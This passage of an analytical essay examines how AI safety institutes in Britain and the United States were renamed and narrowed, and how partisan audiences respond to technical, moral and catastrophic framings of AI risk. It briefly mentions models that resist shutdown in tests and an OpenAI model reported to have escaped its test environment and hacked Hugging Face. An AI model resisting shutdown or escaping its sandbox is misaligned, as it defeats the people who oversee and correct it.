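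Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That seems inconsistent with the institute's founding announcement of November 2023, which promised to explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Kyle made a better argument when he pointed out that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Governments often give different harms to different offices. But the institute had early access to leading companies' models, which a funding competition doesn't provide, so the move may still have weakened the government's work on bias.

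The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* instead read the defence partnership as a turn toward military uses of AI, and argued that advanced models can themselves endanger national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

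A Labour government was narrowing the remit of an institute that a Conservative one had founded, so the change did not follow a simple split between left and right. The timing suggests that the US government's preferences may have mattered more. Three days before the renaming, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle also told Parliament that democracies should rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". He had removed some domestically contested subjects from the institute's remit, but he described its international role in more political terms.

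In the United States, the change of government mattered more. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that in March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told scientists working with its AI Safety Institute to delete "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

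The center's duties also included looking for foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, resisting foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Checking a Chinese model for propaganda requires at least as much political judgment as checking an American one for racial bias. The administration had removed its opponents' concerns and added its own, as it did in the "woke AI" order a month later.

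Some of the work survived the change. The institute had already tested models for help with cyberattacks and biology under President Biden. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organizations that advises it, but "bias and limitations of generative tools" is still among the six subjects of the consortium's working groups, according to FedScoop. Democrats may expect such a group to study discrimination, while Republicans may expect it to study slant against conservatives.

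The international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States was still one of its ten members. The network later met in Seoul and issued a guide to good practice in evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

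An administration that had told its partners to delete "AI safety" remained in a group that compared safety tests. This is the best evidence from the renamings that a technical framing can help, but the administration might have stayed under the old name too, since membership required little.

### Which harms count as technical

Long before governments renamed anything, AI safety researchers were arguing about priorities with researchers in AI ethics, the field in which Silva placed papers on discrimination. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected people AI companies were already harming.

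An article in The Conversation also expressed concern that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place". It said that alignment research might be useful, but that democratic institutions should set the rules.

Whether scientists can measure a harm doesn't explain which political faction it is associated with. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. That finding is as technical as the share of test runs in which a model resists shutdown. In 2025, NIST told its partners to delete "AI fairness" from their objectives.

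The narrower remits mostly kept harms that few people dispute, such as easier access to nerve gas. Americans disagree about what the state should do when a hiring program rejects more Black applicants than white ones. Officials who want an institute to outlast a change of government therefore have a good reason to start with the less disputed harms. Like the bridge engineers' margin of safety, this choice is largely uncontested but not neutral, and people denied jobs by a biased program might reasonably object to it.

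Many ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms: participants who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but not in the third.

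Individuals can worry about two problems at once, but an institute has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding and regulatory attention. Britain's institute did drop a stated interest in bias, but officials justified the change by citing weapons and crime more than extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts another part of the distraction argument, that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, and suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

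### How partisans respond

American voters of both parties support strong safety measures in most recent polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. The table shows support by party for some of the survey's proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
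|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Federal national-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so chance could easily produce gaps of about seven points, though the difference over export controls is larger. The security wording did relatively better among Republicans, but they still supported "safety" testing more than "national-security" testing, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the word "safety" put them off. The two questions differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the renamings appealed more to politicians than to voters.

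The wording of the questions also made agreement easier. The mandatory standards were meant to prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control, and did not require fair treatment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive of bias audits in hiring and of rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair", though the results don't show which of those three words lowered their support for the rules.

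Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation, and left–right ideology made no difference. The ideology result pools all seven countries, so the United States could still be an exception. In China, the preference for safety was too weak to rule out chance.

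None of these studies compares a technical argument with a moral one. A field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, came closer. In late 2021 they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators about AI. Some emails gave expert information and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error. The stories increased clicks and webinar registrations by 30 percent compared with a basic message about the organization, about as much as the expert information did. Ethical messages engaged legislators of both parties as much as economic ones. Clicks and registrations don't show that a legislator will support a law, but the experiment gives no sign that neutral language has a special advantage with politicians.

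Technical or catastrophic themes may make it harder to mobilize voters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a movement, so they measured which messages motivate people. Those messages may not be the ones that bring opponents together. Messages about jobs might even divide the parties. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 50 percent of employed Democrats but 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing work to AI.

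### When expertise widens the gap

Advocates of the technical framing usually expect shared evidence to bring people closer together. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, has argued that it can do the opposite, because people tend to fit their beliefs about risk to the values of groups they belong to. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that the people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change.

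Kahan's best-known experiment used invented data. One group of participants saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 out of 298 (75 percent) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (84 percent) of those who didn't. The cream therefore failed, although the larger number of users who improved makes it look successful. Participants who were good with numbers usually recognized that it had failed. Another group saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. In this group, participants who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. For less skilled participants, the difference was about 25 points.

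In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a large preregistered replication that supported only part of this result. People again favored politically welcome answers, but there was no good evidence that this tendency grew steadily with numerical skill. It is safer to conclude that skill doesn't reliably protect people from partisan error.

Another of Kahan's experiments, published in 2009, may be more relevant to AI because it concerned an unfamiliar technology, nanotechnology. After Americans read balanced information about its risks and benefits, those with different cultural values disagreed more about it. Attitudes to AI already vary with similar values. *What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 American adults and found that individualism and egalitarianism were important influences.

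If Kahan is right about new technologies, experts need to establish common tests before the parties adopt fixed positions, and they may already be running out of time. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, but that they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 and very different ones two years later.

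Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to identify factors that might make AI policy partisan. These include competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, who takes part, and which part of government handles the issue. A technical framing could help rivals agree on a definition and on giving the work to an agency like NIST. It would do little to settle disputes over policy tools, since a legislator who dislikes mandates will still dislike a well-designed mandatory test.

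### Arguing in the other side's moral terms

The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer proposed a different way to reach opponents: appeal to their values instead of using the arguments that persuade your own side. People seldom do this unprompted. In 2013, Feinberg and Willer reported that conservatives who read about pollution as contamination of something pure became almost as supportive of environmental protection as liberals. Two years later, they reported that conservatives were more open to same-sex marriage when the argument stressed gay couples' patriotism.

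Replications have given mixed results. In two later experiments with 4,138 people in total, an economically progressive candidate gained support by speaking of patriotism, family and tradition. But *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered climate experiment with 715 American adults, found that matching a message to people's moral values didn't increase support for policy, though a mismatch made the message seem less effective.

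Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried the method on AI in healthcare. In their first attempt, an argument about reducing disease persuaded conservatives no better than one about equal access, and it persuaded liberals less. They then gave 200 conservatives an argument based on purity, tradition and loyalty or one based on fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 after the purity, tradition and loyalty argument and 6.26 after the fairness and care argument, an effect size of 0.01. They were trying to increase acceptance of AI, so a moral argument for restricting it might work better.

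Party attitudes have also shifted since then. Castelo and Ward found that conservatives saw more danger than liberals did in consequential uses of AI, such as driverless cars. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 61 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 percent of Republicans. A message that matches one party's attitude to AI may therefore go out of date within a few years.

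It may be easier to tell everyone the same story. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that included conservative and liberal men and women. One sequence of messages worked with all of them. It began with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophes. The sequence combines the concerns of the ethics and safety camps, whose experts often present the two as rivals. But focus groups are small, and they show how people react in a room more than how they vote.

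### Openly moral coalitions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that did not claim to be neutral but attracted an unusually wide political coalition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

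The statement's preamble listed several fears, including loss of freedom and dignity, national security risks and extinction, so signatories could endorse the ban for different reasons. The condition about scientific consensus gave experts a role, but the condition about public support meant their approval wouldn't be enough. The coalition was also easy to join because nobody had built superintelligence and no signatory had to decide which government would enforce the ban or who would declare a consensus. Bannon and Rice would probably disagree on both questions.

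A similar alliance faced a more severe test in the US Senate in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn had joined Democrats in opposing it, with arguments about protecting children, artists and the rights of states. The margin overstates their agreement, because even the provision's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Still, opponents from both parties defeated a proposal that large AI companies wanted, and did so mostly without technical arguments.

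Moral language can also divide people. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found especially strong agreement among American voters with a statement that AI was undermining the country's most cherished ideals. But voters split over the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. Both statements are openly moral, so the difference must come from their claims about AI.

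The senators whom Semafor interviewed in May 2026 about talks with China did not split strictly by party either. Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue and wanted "some kind of international agreement." He gave a concern about values as a reason to talk, saying that China would face "threats on their culture" just as the United States would. Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared theft of intellectual property and doubted that China was trustworthy. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted more details. Lankford was backing a president of his own party, so his support doesn't show that he would have accepted the same talks under Biden.
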